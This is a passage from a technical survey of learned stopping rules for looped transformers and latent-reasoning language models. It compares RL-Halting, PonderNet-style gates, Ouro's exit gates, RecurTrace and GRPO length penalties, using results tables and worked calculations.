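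### Using the halting output on new puzzles

The results are mixed when researchers do switch on TRM's halting output. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, tested it on a task that requires keeping track of a series of reorderings of five objects. The networks trained on sequences of up to 32 reorderings and then had to handle 128. Ordinary TRM did poorly, so the team added a layer that combines neighbouring items. They compared this version with their own network, FPRM, which has no halting output and stops when its state almost ceases to change. A5 and S5 are two sets of permitted reorderings:

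| Network | Accuracy, A5 | Accuracy, S5 |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TRM, all steps | 91.4% | 97.2% |
| Modified TRM, learned halting | 65.3% | 96.2% |
| FPRM, stops when its state settles | 98.1% | 98.8% |

On A5, TRM took more steps on longer sequences, but halting still lowered its accuracy by 26 points. Its estimates probably became overconfident on sequences four times as long as those in training. On S5 it lost little accuracy, but it learned to vary the number of steps in only a few training runs and always ran to the maximum in the others. Learned halting can therefore be inconsistent between runs even without Q-learning's moving targets.

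FPRM's layers also differ from TRM's, so its higher scores may not be due to its stopping rule. The step counts don't translate directly into time, because in Movahedi and colleagues' implementation a finished example stays in its batch until the last example halts.

The halting output was more useful for choosing between answers. Dillon ran 12 attempts at each Sudoku in parallel, using three separately trained networks and four rotations of the puzzle, and took the answer from whichever attempt halted first:

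| Method | Accuracy | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| One network, all steps | 85.0% | 16 |
| Average of 12 attempts, all steps | 91.5% | 192 |
| First of 12 attempts to halt | 97.2% | 18.5 |

The last method used only slightly more computation than one full run and made less than a fifth as many errors. Most of the gain in accuracy came from having several attempts and a way to identify a good one. Early halting meant those attempts took little computation, since the first to halt usually did so after one or two steps. Dillon concludes that speed is a sign of confidence, but the experiment does not separate the effect of speed from that of the halting estimate. Running every attempt for the same number of steps and choosing the one with the highest estimate would show whether halting first adds any information.

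## RL-Halting: learned stopping as a way to train looped transformers

In HRM and TRM, learned halting mattered mainly during training, since both networks usually run all their steps on new puzzles. Kuo and colleagues use learned stopping specifically as a training method. Their system, RL-Halting, uses a policy gradient to learn how many loops a looped transformer should take on each training input. They aim to train a network that still works on inputs longer than any it has trained on.

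### Runs that agree in training and differ beyond it

Kuo and colleagues trained networks on inputs shorter than 20 symbols and tested them on lengths from 20 to 60, in steps of five. Their main task is adding two binary numbers, where the length is the number of digits in each. An answer counts as right only if every symbol is right.

The network's design comes from *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024). The network repeats a block of three transformer layers and adds the original input back to its state on each loop. That paper matched the number of loops in training to the length of the input, and reported almost perfect addition on numbers ten digits longer than any in training.

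Kuo and colleagues trained such networks from 32 random starts. Runs that were equally good at short sums differed widely on longer ones. Some could still add numbers with well over 20 digits, while others failed soon after 20. Fixing the initial weights or the order of the training examples did not remove the variation. Ordinary transformers with 3 or 60 separate layers varied much less, but only because they all failed on longer sums.

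Transformers without loops can have this problem too. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) describes ordinary transformers with a different way of encoding positions. Some were almost perfect at adding 100-digit numbers, but accuracy varied greatly between random starts.

Kuo and colleagues call this a selection problem. A looped network can represent both a procedure for adding numbers of any length and procedures that work only on short numbers, and the training examples don't distinguish between them.

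### How RL-Halting trains the gate

For each batch of training examples, the method works as follows:

1. The network runs for 20 loops. After each loop, a stopping gate consisting of one linear layer reads the average of the hidden vectors and outputs a stopping probability.
2. The program draws one depth for each example from the resulting stopping distribution.
3. It computes the loss at that depth only, and trains the main network on it by ordinary backpropagation.
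4. It takes the negative of this loss as the reward, subtracts a baseline and updates the gate with REINFORCE.

The baseline is a moving average, updated after each batch to 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the batch's average reward. Suppose the baseline is −0.5 and the answer at the sampled depth has a loss of 0.2, which gives a reward of −0.2. The reward is 0.3 above the baseline, so training makes that depth more likely for similar inputs.

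Training also includes a bonus of 0.001 times the entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, to encourage the gate to spread its probability over several depths. With 20 depths, the entropy is at most about 3, so the bonus is at most about 0.003. Like PonderNet's prior, it therefore matters mainly when several depths are almost equally good. In those cases, chance could otherwise push the gate towards one depth.

Without this small bonus, the gate settled almost entirely on one shallow depth, and accuracy on long sums fell from 45.0% to 12.5%. Raising the bonus's weight to 0.1 also lowered accuracy, to 31.4%.

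Training also blocks the gate's gradients from reaching the main network, so the noisy policy gradient changes only the gate. The gate still affects the main network indirectly, because it determines which answers receive a training signal.

### Oracle accuracy and policy accuracy

A network can fail on a 40-digit sum because it never reaches the right answer, or because it reaches the right answer after some loop but stops at a different loop. Kuo and colleagues use two measures to tell these failures apart.

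Oracle accuracy counts an input of length n as solved if the answer is right at any depth from 1 to n + 2. Picking that depth requires knowing the answer, so this measure is only a diagnostic. Policy accuracy uses a stopping rule that would be available in practice. A network trained with 20 loops always runs 20, and one trained with length-matched or random loop counts runs n. RL-Halting uses the depth with the highest stopping probability, up to 30.

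These are the averages for binary addition over all nine test lengths. The spread is the standard deviation of oracle accuracy across runs, in percentage points:

| Loops in training | Oracle accuracy | Policy accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 |
| Equal to the length | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 |
| Random, within 5 of the length | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 |
| RL-Halting | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 |

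RL-Halting was the most accurate on both measures and varied least between runs. With 32 runs per method, its lead of more than ten points is unlikely to be due to chance. The practical gain is smaller than that lead may suggest. A network that was perfect up to 35 digits and always wrong from 40 would score 44%. RL-Halting's average oracle accuracy stayed above 90% up to 30 digits, compared with 25 digits for the fixed and random schedules.

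The random schedule gave slightly lower oracle accuracy than the fixed one but much higher policy accuracy. When the researchers varied the number of loops at test time, the answers of networks trained at random depths changed less from one loop to the next, so stopping at exactly the right loop mattered less.

Earlier work had linked this kind of stability to success on harder problems. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, studied networks that repeat a step until their state settles. Networks that settled into the same state from different starting states did better on problems harder than the training examples, and changing the training to encourage this improved the results.

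The difference between oracle and policy accuracy is only a rough measure of how well a network stops. Instability can inflate oracle accuracy, since one right answer at any depth is enough. The fixed network may also have had a poor stopping rule, because it took 20 loops even on 60-digit sums. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* tested a simple alternative that runs the network for a maximum number of loops and picks the most confident answer. Kuo and colleagues did not try this rule, which might have closed part of the fixed network's 16-point gap.

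### Three more tasks and a failure on Copy

The other tasks are Dyck-1, which involves nested brackets of one type, Unique Set, which asks for the distinct symbols in a sequence in order of first appearance, and Copy, which asks for the input again. Each entry gives oracle accuracy first and policy accuracy second, from 18 random starts:

| Loops in training | Dyck-1 | Unique Set | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
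| Always 20 | 84.6% / 51.8% | 66.1% / 24.4% | 62.3% / 33.0% |
| Equal to the length | 66.6% / 34.2% | 78.5% / 64.5% | 68.7% / 43.8% |
| Random, within 5 of the length | 88.2% / 85.4% | 73.2% / 68.8% | 55.9% / 54.4% |
| RL-Halting | 97.5% / 93.2% | 82.8% / 77.5% | 43.2% / 41.3% |

RL-Halting did best on Dyck-1 and Unique Set. On Dyck-1, its spread was 3.6 points, compared with 33.3 for length-matched loops, and its average oracle accuracy was still at least 90% at length 60.

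On Copy, RL-Halting had the lowest oracle accuracy of the four, 25 points below length-matched loops. Under a practical stopping rule, it was only 2.5 points behind length-matched loops and 13 behind random ones. Its spread across runs was again the smallest, at 2.7 points, so nearly every run learned a similarly limited way of copying.

RL-Halting can make training settle reliably, but not necessarily on a procedure that works on longer inputs. The gate's reward comes entirely from inputs shorter than 20 symbols, so if two procedures both solve those inputs, the reward does not favour the one that would also work at length 60.

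### Why varying the depth steadies training

Kuo and colleagues attribute the instability to the link between length and number of loops in training. With length-matched loops, a network always answers a 12-digit sum at loop 12, so it can learn a procedure that works only at that loop. This can't be the whole explanation, because results also varied widely for a network that always takes 20 loops, which has no such link. Randomly varying that network's number of loops between 15 and 25 left oracle accuracy at 34.2% but cut the spread from 7.4 to 4.7 points.

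Their second account covers both cases. Suppose the gradient at each depth is the sum of a part that nearby depths share and a leftover part specific to that depth. Training at one depth follows both parts at every update. Training at random depths follows, on average, the mean of the gradients, in which the leftover parts partly cancel. If each leftover part has a length of at most B, and ρ is a limit between 0 and 1 on how closely any two of them align, then averaging over m depths leaves a remainder whose squared length is at most

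B² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

With 11 depths, the limit on the remainder's length is about 30% of B when ρ = 0 and 74% when ρ = 0.5, so averaging helps much less when the leftover parts point in similar directions. The argument also doesn't cover whether the shared part leads to a procedure that works on longer inputs, which is consistent with the result on Copy.

If averaging is what steadies training, random sampling should not be necessary. The researchers tested this on addition by training a network on all the depths within 5 of the length at every update, with equal weight:

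| Depths trained at each update | Oracle accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| One, equal to the length | 22.1% | 9.9 |
| One, random within 5 of the length | 30.9% | 5.9 |
| All within 5 of the length | 27.6% | 3.9 |

Supervising many depths at once reduced the spread more than random sampling did. This is good evidence that covering several depths steadies training and that randomness is unnecessary for this. Random sampling was still about three points more accurate, and the reason is unclear from the experiment. Randomness also mattered in SAN's reading comprehension results, where averaging all the steps helped only when training also dropped some of them at random.

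Varying the depth can also help a network learn its training task. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that looped transformers trained with a varying number of loops learned to follow longer chains of reasoning than those trained with a fixed number.

### A policy gradient against PonderNet's loss

Kuo and colleagues also trained a gate with a loss like PonderNet's, which weights the error at each depth by the probability of stopping there. On binary addition, its oracle accuracy was 29.4%, with a spread of 15.1 points, more than five times RL-Halting's spread. The results depended heavily on the order of the training data, and the gate often settled almost entirely on one depth.

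The researchers suggest a feedback loop. If early batches happen to make one depth slightly more likely, its error gets more weight, its answers improve, and the gate becomes even more likely to choose it.

RL-Halting has the same loop, however. The PonderNet-style loss weights Lₖ, the error at depth k, by pₖ, whereas RL-Halting gives it full weight but samples it with probability pₖ, so the average update to the main network's answers is Σₖ pₖ ∇Lₖ in both cases. The average update to the gate is also the same apart from the entropy bonus, and without that bonus RL-Halting's gate collapsed in much the same way.

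The cause must therefore lie in the remaining differences. PonderNet normally lets the gate's gradients flow into the main network, so training can change the network's hidden vectors to suit the gate, whereas RL-Halting blocks those gradients. Sampling noise may also have helped by keeping the gate from settling on one depth early in training. Testing a PonderNet-style gate with blocked gradients would distinguish these explanations, but the study does not include this test.

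Uneven tuning may also favour RL-Halting in the comparison. The team reports three weights for RL-Halting's entropy bonus but only one, 0.01, for the PonderNet-style version, which used an entropy bonus instead of the original PonderNet's geometric prior.

Independent evidence also points to a problem with training the gate and network together. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* tested gates trained with PonderNet's loss on arithmetic expressions of up to ten operations, using a network that could run up to six loops. It compared them with a network trained on its answers at all six depths, with fixed weights that favoured early loops. After training, this network stopped as soon as its best answer had a clear enough lead over the next. It reached 95% accuracy with an average of 1.4 loops and 98% with 1.5. A network with a linear gate and a prior that favoured early loops to the same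 degree needed 2.8 loops to reach 95% and never reached 98%.

The researchers then froze both networks and trained new gates on them. A new gate worked well on the network trained with fixed weights but did not improve the other one. The original gate had therefore done more harm through its effect on training than through its choice of when to stop. ReasoNet's result on large graphs, which involved a different task, lacked this kind of test.

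Fixed weights sometimes do worse than learned ones. On binary addition, equal weights on the 11 depths around the length gave 27.6%, far below RL-Halting's 45.0%. But the researchers guessed that range, and another fixed range might have done better. They could have tested this by recording the depths that RL-Halting chose for each length, then training a new network without a gate on depths drawn at random from the same distribution.

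### REINFORCE's reputation for instability

Banino and colleagues rejected REINFORCE because of its high variance, and SAN's designers gave up learned stopping partly because they considered reinforcement learning unstable. In the RL-Halting experiments, however, a sampled policy gradient gave the most consistent results on all four tasks, while an exact gradient gave the least consistent results on addition. A high-variance gradient evidently doesn't have to produce trained networks that vary widely.

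The conditions suited REINFORCE, though. The gate is a single linear layer that chooses one depth per input, and noise in its gradient estimates can't directly affect the main network. Training also averages that noise over 64 examples per batch and 100,000 updates.

Using the loss as the reward probably helps too. Once the network solves the training inputs, the loss is close to zero at the depths it uses, so the gradient noise shrinks too. For a single choice between stopping and continuing, each with probability 0.5 and with no baseline, the gradient estimate for the gate's logit has a variance of 0.25 if both options lead to a right answer and earn a reward of 1. If both instead have a loss of 0.01, the variance is 0.000025.

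RL-Halting was more sensitive to its settings than to its random starts. Changing the weight of the entropy bonus could lower its accuracy on addition by more than 30 points. The results weaken the claim that REINFORCE is too noisy to train a single stopping gate, but do not show that it works without careful tuning. They also have little bearing on networks that make hundreds of stopping decisions per input, where Figurnov and colleagues found that REINFORCE did badly.

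### Twenty loops on every batch

RL-Halting has no compute penalty and is not meant to save computation. Every training batch runs all 20 loops, whatever depths the program samples. Plain REINFORCE would need the gate outputs only up to the sampled stop, but the entropy bonus depends on the whole stopping distribution.

Stopping each example at its sampled depth would save little, because a batch has to run until its last example finishes. A batch needed 19.99 loops on average when each example's loop count was chosen at random within 5 of its length, and 18.97 when the loop count matched the length. In a separate timing test, all four methods took about two and a half hours to train.

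A lower maximum number of loops would save more computation. With a limit of 10 loops in training, RL-Halting's oracle accuracy on addition was 48.7%, slightly higher than with 20. A limit of 5 reduced it to 26.3%. The network evidently doesn't need one loop per digit, since it learned to add 19-digit numbers in at most 10 loops.

The stopping rule used in testing is also a poor way to save time. To find the depth with the highest stopping probability, the network has to continue until the probability left for later depths is smaller than the highest so far. If it has a 30% chance of stopping at loop 8 and a 50% chance of stopping later, a later loop could still have a higher probability than loop 8. In their survey *Looped Transformers*, Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) make the general point that choosing an earlier answer saves nothing if the network has already run the later loops. They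 conclude that Kuo and colleagues' results do not directly establish any saving.

### Random depths in larger models

All of these experiments used a small three-layer block on artificial tasks, and a training run took less than four hours on one GPU. Kuo and colleagues leave open whether the results carry over to pre-trained models and realistic reasoning. More evidence supports varying the depth at random than learning it.

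In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) trained looped language models with random depths. They drew a separate depth for each text sequence, whereas earlier methods drew one for a whole group of sequences. This reduced sudden jumps in the loss during training. In a 140-million-parameter model, the loss on new text after one loop fell from 8.99 to 3.38, while the loss after eight loops hardly changed.

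Ladhak, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *One Model to Loop Them All*, tested the averaging of depths more directly, using a model with 500 million parameters and one to five loops. They kept the probability of each number of loops the same and changed only how many different numbers contributed to one update:

| Different depths in one update | Loss after one loop | Loss after five loops |
|---|---|---|
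| One | 1.687 | 1.632 |
| At most two | 1.683 | 1.627 |
| Up to five | 1.677 | 1.619 |

Mixing more depths in each update lowered the loss at every number of loops, although updates with up to five depths took 36% longer. This fits the gradient-averaging account but tests a different part of it. Kuo and colleagues' batches already mixed many depths, even when the number of loops was matched to input length, because the inputs had different lengths. Their random schedule added several depths for inputs of the same length.

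Ladhak and colleagues also found that a model trained at a single depth had a lower loss at that depth than the model trained at mixed depths, but the single-depth model got worse as the number of loops rose above or fell below that depth. Neither team used a learned gate to choose the training depths, so the evidence for RL-Halting's advantage over random depths comes only from three of Kuo and colleagues' four small tasks.

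## Looped language models: learned gates against simple stopping rules

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) brought learned stopping to large-scale language-model pretraining with two models called Ouro. They have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Each model applies its whole stack of layers up to four times before predicting each token. On most benchmarks, the Ouro models match ordinary models two to three times their size, although four loops take about four times the computation of one.

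### A gate trained during pretraining

After each loop, Ouro predicts the next token, and a gate with one linear layer outputs a stopping probability for that token. For each token, training minimizes

Σₖ pₖ Lₖ − β H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the stopping distribution. This is PonderNet's loss with a uniform prior.

Zhu and colleagues added the entropy term because the gate otherwise collapses onto the last loop. Later loops usually predict slightly better, which starts the kind of self-reinforcing cycle that Kuo and colleagues suspected in their PonderNet-style gate.

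This loss doesn't penalize extra loops. With β at 0.05, its value for most of pretraining, the ideal gate is only about 2.7 times as likely to stop at one loop as at another whose loss is 0.05 higher. If loops 3 and 4 predict equally well, the gate is equally likely to stop at either, instead of always stopping at loop 3.

The gate can also collapse in the other direction. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes Ouro-style training in which the gate learned early to stop after the first loop. The later loops then received no gradient, and the model continued training as an ordinary transformer. This collapse did not show in the prediction loss, so developers have to monitor the stopping distribution.

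Zhu and colleagues began pretraining Ouro with eight loops, but cut the number to four after seeing sudden jumps in the loss. They also reduced β from 0.1 to 0.05, partly because the entropy term conflicted with the prediction loss.

### A second stage for the gate alone

The team then froze the language model and trained only the gate, using the measured benefit of each loop. Let Iₖ be the fall in a token's loss between loop k − 1 and loop k, or 0 if the loss rose. The target for the probability of continuing after loop k is

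wₖ = logistic(50 × (Iₖ − 0.005)).

An improvement of 0.05 gives a target of 0.90, and no improvement gives 0.44, so a gate that matched its targets perfectly would never output a stopping probability above 0.56. In use, the model adds up the stopping distribution loop by loop and exits once the total reaches a threshold. If the gate outputs 0.56 after every loop, the total is 0.56 after one loop, 0.81 after two and 0.92 after three. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore keep the model running for three loops even if the extra loops achieved nothing.

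The target also rewards loops that only make the model more confident in a word it has already chosen. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports that Ouro and two similar models had settled on their final word for 76% to 89% of answer tokens after the first loop. The predicted probabilities changed mostly in later loops, and Ouro's gate signalled a stop several loops after the word had settled.

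### Accuracy at different depths

These are some of Ouro's scores when every token gets the same number of loops. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and OlympiadBench contains competition problems in mathematics and science. The last column is for a version that the team trained further to write out its reasoning:

| Loops | MMLU, 1.4B | MMLU, 2.6B | OlympiadBench, 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
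| 1 | 41.2% | 51.6% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 67.6% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 74.6% | 76.4% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 72.2% | 39.3% |

The fourth loop adds about one point or less, so a fixed depth of three is already a strong competitor for any gate.

Zhu and colleagues compared stopping rules on MMLU. At an average of 2.5 loops, the gate from the second stage scored 66% and the gate from pretraining about 64%. They write that even the pretraining gate substantially outperforms a fixed depth, but in their figures for the 1.4B model, it has little or no lead at 2.5 loops. Running two loops on a random half of the questions and three on the rest would score about 63.6%. The second-stage gate beats that baseline more clearly, by a little over two points. An untrained rule that stops when the hidden state changes little from one loop to the next came within one or two points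 of the second-stage gate.

### Reinforcement learning on Ouro

Zhu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers to mathematics problems, but it brought no significant gain. They mainly blame the variable depth, because standard software for fast generation assumes that every token takes the same path through the model. In one attempt, they generated text with all four loops but computed the loss as if the model had exited early, so the loss was based on a different depth from the one that produced the text. In another, they fixed the depth at four. Training then ran normally but still did not help, possibly because the models had little left to gain after extensive supervised training.

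Unlike these two attempts, *LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward to teach the gate when to stop, through a policy gradient. For each hard-to-predict token, it samples several exit steps. The reward for each step is the log-probability of the right token at that step, minus the log-probability from a slowly updated copy of the model, minus a penalty for taking more loops than the copy. The method subtracts the average reward over the samples as a baseline and adds an entropy bonus to discourage collapse.

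On the hardest tokens, the 2.6B model's accuracy rose from 34.4% to 37.2% while its average depth fell from 3.5 loops to 2.3. Ordinary training on the same data reached 35.2%. The policy gradient accounts for only part of these changes, because the method also trains the model to predict better at early loops. In the 1.4B model, average depth across three difficulty levels fell from about 3.5 loops to 2.8. It still fell to 3.1 when the team removed both the policy gradient and a term that limits how far the model can drift.

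Tang and colleagues also tried GRPO, a common policy-gradient method that compares several written answers to the same question. The 1.4B model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 78% to 4%. This probably reflects their particular set-up, since *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) reports that 100 steps of GRPO raised the score of the reasoning version of the same model by 1.2 points across five mathematics benchmarks. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) describes a method that beat GRPO by spreading the reward over all the loops, but it used a fixed number of loops, so the model could not stop early.

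### What the gate does to training

A gate trained together with its model also sets how much each loop's answer counts toward the training loss. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* isolates this effect by comparing gated networks with networks whose loss weights were fixed in advance, in the experiment on arithmetic expressions from the previous section.

The researchers did not tell the network how long each expression was, so it had to infer the difficulty. They stopped the fixed-weight networks either at the same loop every time or once the best answer had a sufficient lead. The fuller results below add equal weights and a more powerful, two-layer gate. They give the average number of loops, out of at most six, needed to reach two levels of accuracy, over three random starts:

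| Training | Stopping rule | Loops for 95% | Loops for 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | Same depth | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Equal fixed weights | Lead | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Linear gate, uniform prior | Gate | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Two-layer gate, uniform prior | Gate | 4.3 | not reached |
| Fixed weights favouring early loops | Same depth | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Fixed weights favouring early loops | Lead | 1.4 | 1.5 |
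| Linear gate, prior favouring early loops | Gate | 2.8 | not reached |
| Two-layer gate, prior favouring early loops | Gate | 3.6 | not reached |

In the network with fixed weights favouring early loops, adapting the depth cut the loops needed for 95% accuracy from 2.5 to 1.4. But the linear gate with the matching prior needed 2.8 loops, more than the fixed-weight network needed without adapting its depth.

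The gates learned which expressions were hard and gave them more loops, but the answers at those loops were not accurate enough. One gated network got only 76% right even when it ran all six loops, while its fixed-weight counterpart got 100%. A more powerful gate can't correct answers that training has left inaccurate, which fits the earlier finding that new gates did not fix a frozen network of this kind.

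Training the gate and the network together clearly did harm here, though fixed weights are not always better, as RL-Halting's lead on binary addition showed.

### RecurTrace: copying an oracle

Training the gate after the model avoids the problem, because the gate can no longer affect the answers. *RecurTrace* applies this to Qwen3, a family of ordinary pretrained language models. It keeps the original weights frozen, repeats three of the middle layers, and lets each one attend to its own states from up to three earlier loops. A gate then uses the average state over the question to set one depth for the whole question.

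The gate learns to copy an oracle, a rule that uses the right answer and so is available only in training. The oracle's target after loop k is "continue" if

min(Lₖ₊₁, Lₖ₊₂, …) < Lₖ − δ,

where δ is a small margin. In words, the gate should continue if any deeper loop would give a noticeably lower loss. Ouro's second-stage target measures only what the latest loop has just achieved. The oracle looks ahead, so it can recommend continuing through a useless loop to reach a useful one.

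The researchers tested the 1.7-billion-parameter version on 2,400 multiple-choice mathematics problems from a set called MathQA. The results are averages over three training runs:

| Stopping rule | Mean loops | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always one loop | 1.00 | 1,199 |
| Always two loops | 2.00 | 1,313 |
| Always eight loops | 8.00 | 1,287 |
| Always sixteen loops | 16.00 | 1,141 |
| Stop when confident | 5.63 | 1,299 |
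| Oracle-trained gate, at least two loops | 2.04 | 1,366 |

The gate got 53 more answers right than the best fixed depth, a gain of 2.2 percentage points, with almost the same computation. The difference was statistically significant in each training run. The confidence rule did worse than a fixed depth of two loops, probably because it kept running on questions that further loops could not help.

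Requiring at least two loops matters more than the gate. Without this minimum, the gate mostly stopped after one loop. Moving every question from one loop to two added 114 right answers, more than twice as many as the gate added, and a designer can make that change by hand. With the minimum in place, 97.3% of questions stopped at exactly two loops. The gate's whole gain came from the roughly 65 questions that ran longer, of which 56 changed from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong. Picking the best depth for each question using the known answers would have reached 61.0%. The gate reached 56.9%, which is about a third of the way from the accuracy of two fixed loops to that limit.

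On five other question sets, gates without the minimum beat the best fixed depth by 0.8 to 2.4 points, using 1.1 to 2.8 loops on average. Each set needed its own gate and threshold, which is a practical drawback for a general-purpose model.

### Gates and simple rules on the same model

Researchers can compare stopping rules directly on Ouro by applying them to the same frozen model. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* did this for both Ouro models on six benchmarks, choosing thresholds on separate questions. In three of the twelve cases, the best simple rule was more accurate than Ouro's gate and used fewer loops. The gate was better on both measures in two cases, and the other seven were ties or trade-offs. The best simple rule also varied from case to case, so a designer would first have to find out which one to use.

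*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) showed with the 1.4B model that the result also depends on how researchers choose the thresholds. One method accepted any threshold that lowered accuracy on development questions by at most one percentage point. A stricter method also required the upper end of the estimated range for that loss to be at most one point. Pagadala then compared Ouro's gate with a new gate, trained on the frozen model to predict whether the answer would change again.

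With the looser method, Ouro's gate saved 35.9% of the loops and the new gate saved 33.7%, but five of the six chosen settings lost more than a point on the test questions. With the stricter method, every loss stayed within a point. The new gate then saved the most, 23.9%, compared with 18.6% for Ouro's gate and 8.3% for the best fixed depths. One untrained rule, which stops when the probabilities of the possible answers barely change between loops, saved 23.8%. The other six untrained rules saved between 14.9% and 17.9%, less than Ouro's gate.

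The new gate was also less reliable on unfamiliar questions. On Social IQa, a benchmark outside its development data, it stopped after two loops on 1,785 of 1,930 questions and lost 3.3 points of accuracy. Ouro's gate lost no accuracy on this benchmark but saved less than 3% of the loops.

These savings are estimates, because Ouro's released code runs all four loops and then picks which output to use. Batching also removes much of the saving from early exits, because each pass must continue until its last token exits. Wu and colleagues set the 2.6B model's threshold at 0.5, which hardly affected its predictions, and found that tokens took 3.55 loops on average, while a pass over 32 tokens took 3.96.

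Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, solved much of this by giving each finished token's place in the batch to a new token. On Ouro, their software achieved up to 99% of the estimated maximum speedup. On GSM8K, letting each token exit separately gave higher accuracy than a fixed depth at every average number of loops, both with Ouro's gate and with an untrained rule on another looped model, Huginn. A gate that had to predict the depth before the first loop did poorly.

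The case for adapting the depth is therefore stronger than the case for learning the stopping rule. A learned gate is most useful when extra loops often damage answers or fail to help, as on MathQA, and when the gate is trained on measured improvements without altering the model. If predictions settle reliably, as they mostly do in Ouro, comparing each loop's prediction with the next can save as much computation without any training. A fixed depth is hard to beat when nearly all inputs need the same number of loops.

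## Language models trained by reward to end their reasoning

The gates in Ouro and similar models determine how many loops to run before each token. A language model can also use more computation by reasoning for longer before it starts its answer. It usually writes this reasoning as text, but in latent reasoning each hidden vector becomes the input for the next step. Every step is a full pass through the model, so the total computation depends largely on when the reasoning ends.

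COCONUT and CODI, two common methods for training a model to reason in hidden vectors, normally fix the number of vectors in advance. COCONUT gradually replaces written reasoning with vectors, while CODI trains the model to match the internal state it reaches when it reasons in words. The COCONUT paper tried a learned classifier for deciding when to stop, found that it worked about as well as a fixed number of vectors, and kept the fixed number.

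### A head that continues or stops

In *Learning When to Stop*, Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025) added a stopping gate to Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. The gate is a single linear layer that determines after each vector whether the model continues. They trained the model on GSM8K-Aug, a set of about 385,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions.

The first stage was a supervised warm start using CODI, with a set number of vectors for each problem. One version always used six, the number that had given CODI its best accuracy on this dataset. The other used k + 6 vectors, up to ten, where k is the number of steps in the worked solution.

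The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO on nearly 58,000 problems held back from the first. For each question, the model makes a group of attempts, and GRPO gives each attempt an advantage:

A = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

The advantage then multiplies the gradient of the attempt's log-probability. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and an answer in the wrong format loses a point. Right answers also receive a length term based on

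x = (length − mean length) / (longest − shortest),

calculated over the right answers in the group. If every attempt is right, the term is −0.0001x, which favours short reasoning. If only some are right, Ning and colleagues assume that the question is harder and use +0.1x, which favours long reasoning.

| Version | Accuracy | Mean reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 57.1% | 28.5 |
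| No reasoning | 26.5% | 0 |
| Six vectors, before reinforcement learning | 49.7% | 6 |
| Six vectors, after | 50.1% | 1.8 |
| Vectors based on worked solutions, before | 51.4% | 8.3 |
| Vectors based on worked solutions, after | 48.1% | 1.9 |

The published 53% reduction in reasoning length for the six-vector version counts two marker tokens that the model always uses. The number of vectors alone fell by 71%. The model answered about five more of the 1,319 test questions correctly, which is well within the noise. The version with the more tailored warm start was more accurate before reinforcement learning but answered 43 fewer questions correctly afterward. Each version was run only once, so it is hard to tell whether the warm start caused the drop.

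A fixed-depth control is missing here too. Reinforcement learning trained the whole model, not just the gate, so a model that always took two steps might have done equally well after the same training. There is some sign that the model reasoned for longer on harder questions, because the share of wrong answers rose with the number of steps.

### A penalty weight that cancels out

*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) points out a problem with dividing by the standard deviation when the reward includes a length penalty. If every answer in a group is right, the rewards differ only by the length term. Its weight then multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, and cancels. The weight of 0.0001 on short reasoning, though much smaller than the 0.1 on long reasoning, may therefore not be negligible.

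Suppose four attempts are all correct and take 2, 4, 4 and 6 steps. The shortest gets an advantage of +1.41 and the longest −1.41, whether the weight on length is 0.0001 or 0.1. Now suppose the weight is 0.1 and only two of the four attempts are correct, taking 2 and 6 steps. The shorter one gets a reward of 1.05 and an advantage of 1.10, while the longer one gets a reward of 0.95 and an advantage of 0.90. The gap in advantage between the shortest and longest correct attempts is 2.83 in the first group and 0.20 in the second. The push towards short reasoning is therefore 14 times as strong in the first group, even when its weight is 0.0001, a thousandth of the second group's.

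To avoid dividing by zero, many GRPO implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, which would weaken the effect. The effect may still explain why both of Ning and colleagues' versions ended up averaging fewer than two vectors. When Arora and Zanette tried this normalization with their own penalty, reasoning length fell quickly and accuracy dropped sharply with it.

### SLPO: training the gate on right answers

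*Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a stopping gate to existing COCONUT and CODI models, which always use six vectors, and lets them use up to twelve. Its method, SLPO, also begins with a warm start, but it uses the model's own results instead of the length of a worked solution.

For each training problem, the model produces four different series of vectors, using dropout to vary them. The program then makes the model answer after every length from 3 to 12 and checks each answer. If V is the set of lengths that gave a right answer, the gate's loss for that series is

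−log Σₖ pₖ, summed over the steps k in V,

where pₖ is again the probability of stopping at step k. Suppose the answer is right after 4, 5 and 9 vectors, and the gate gives these lengths probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The sum is 0.6 and the loss is 0.51. Training lowers the loss by moving probability from the other lengths to these three.

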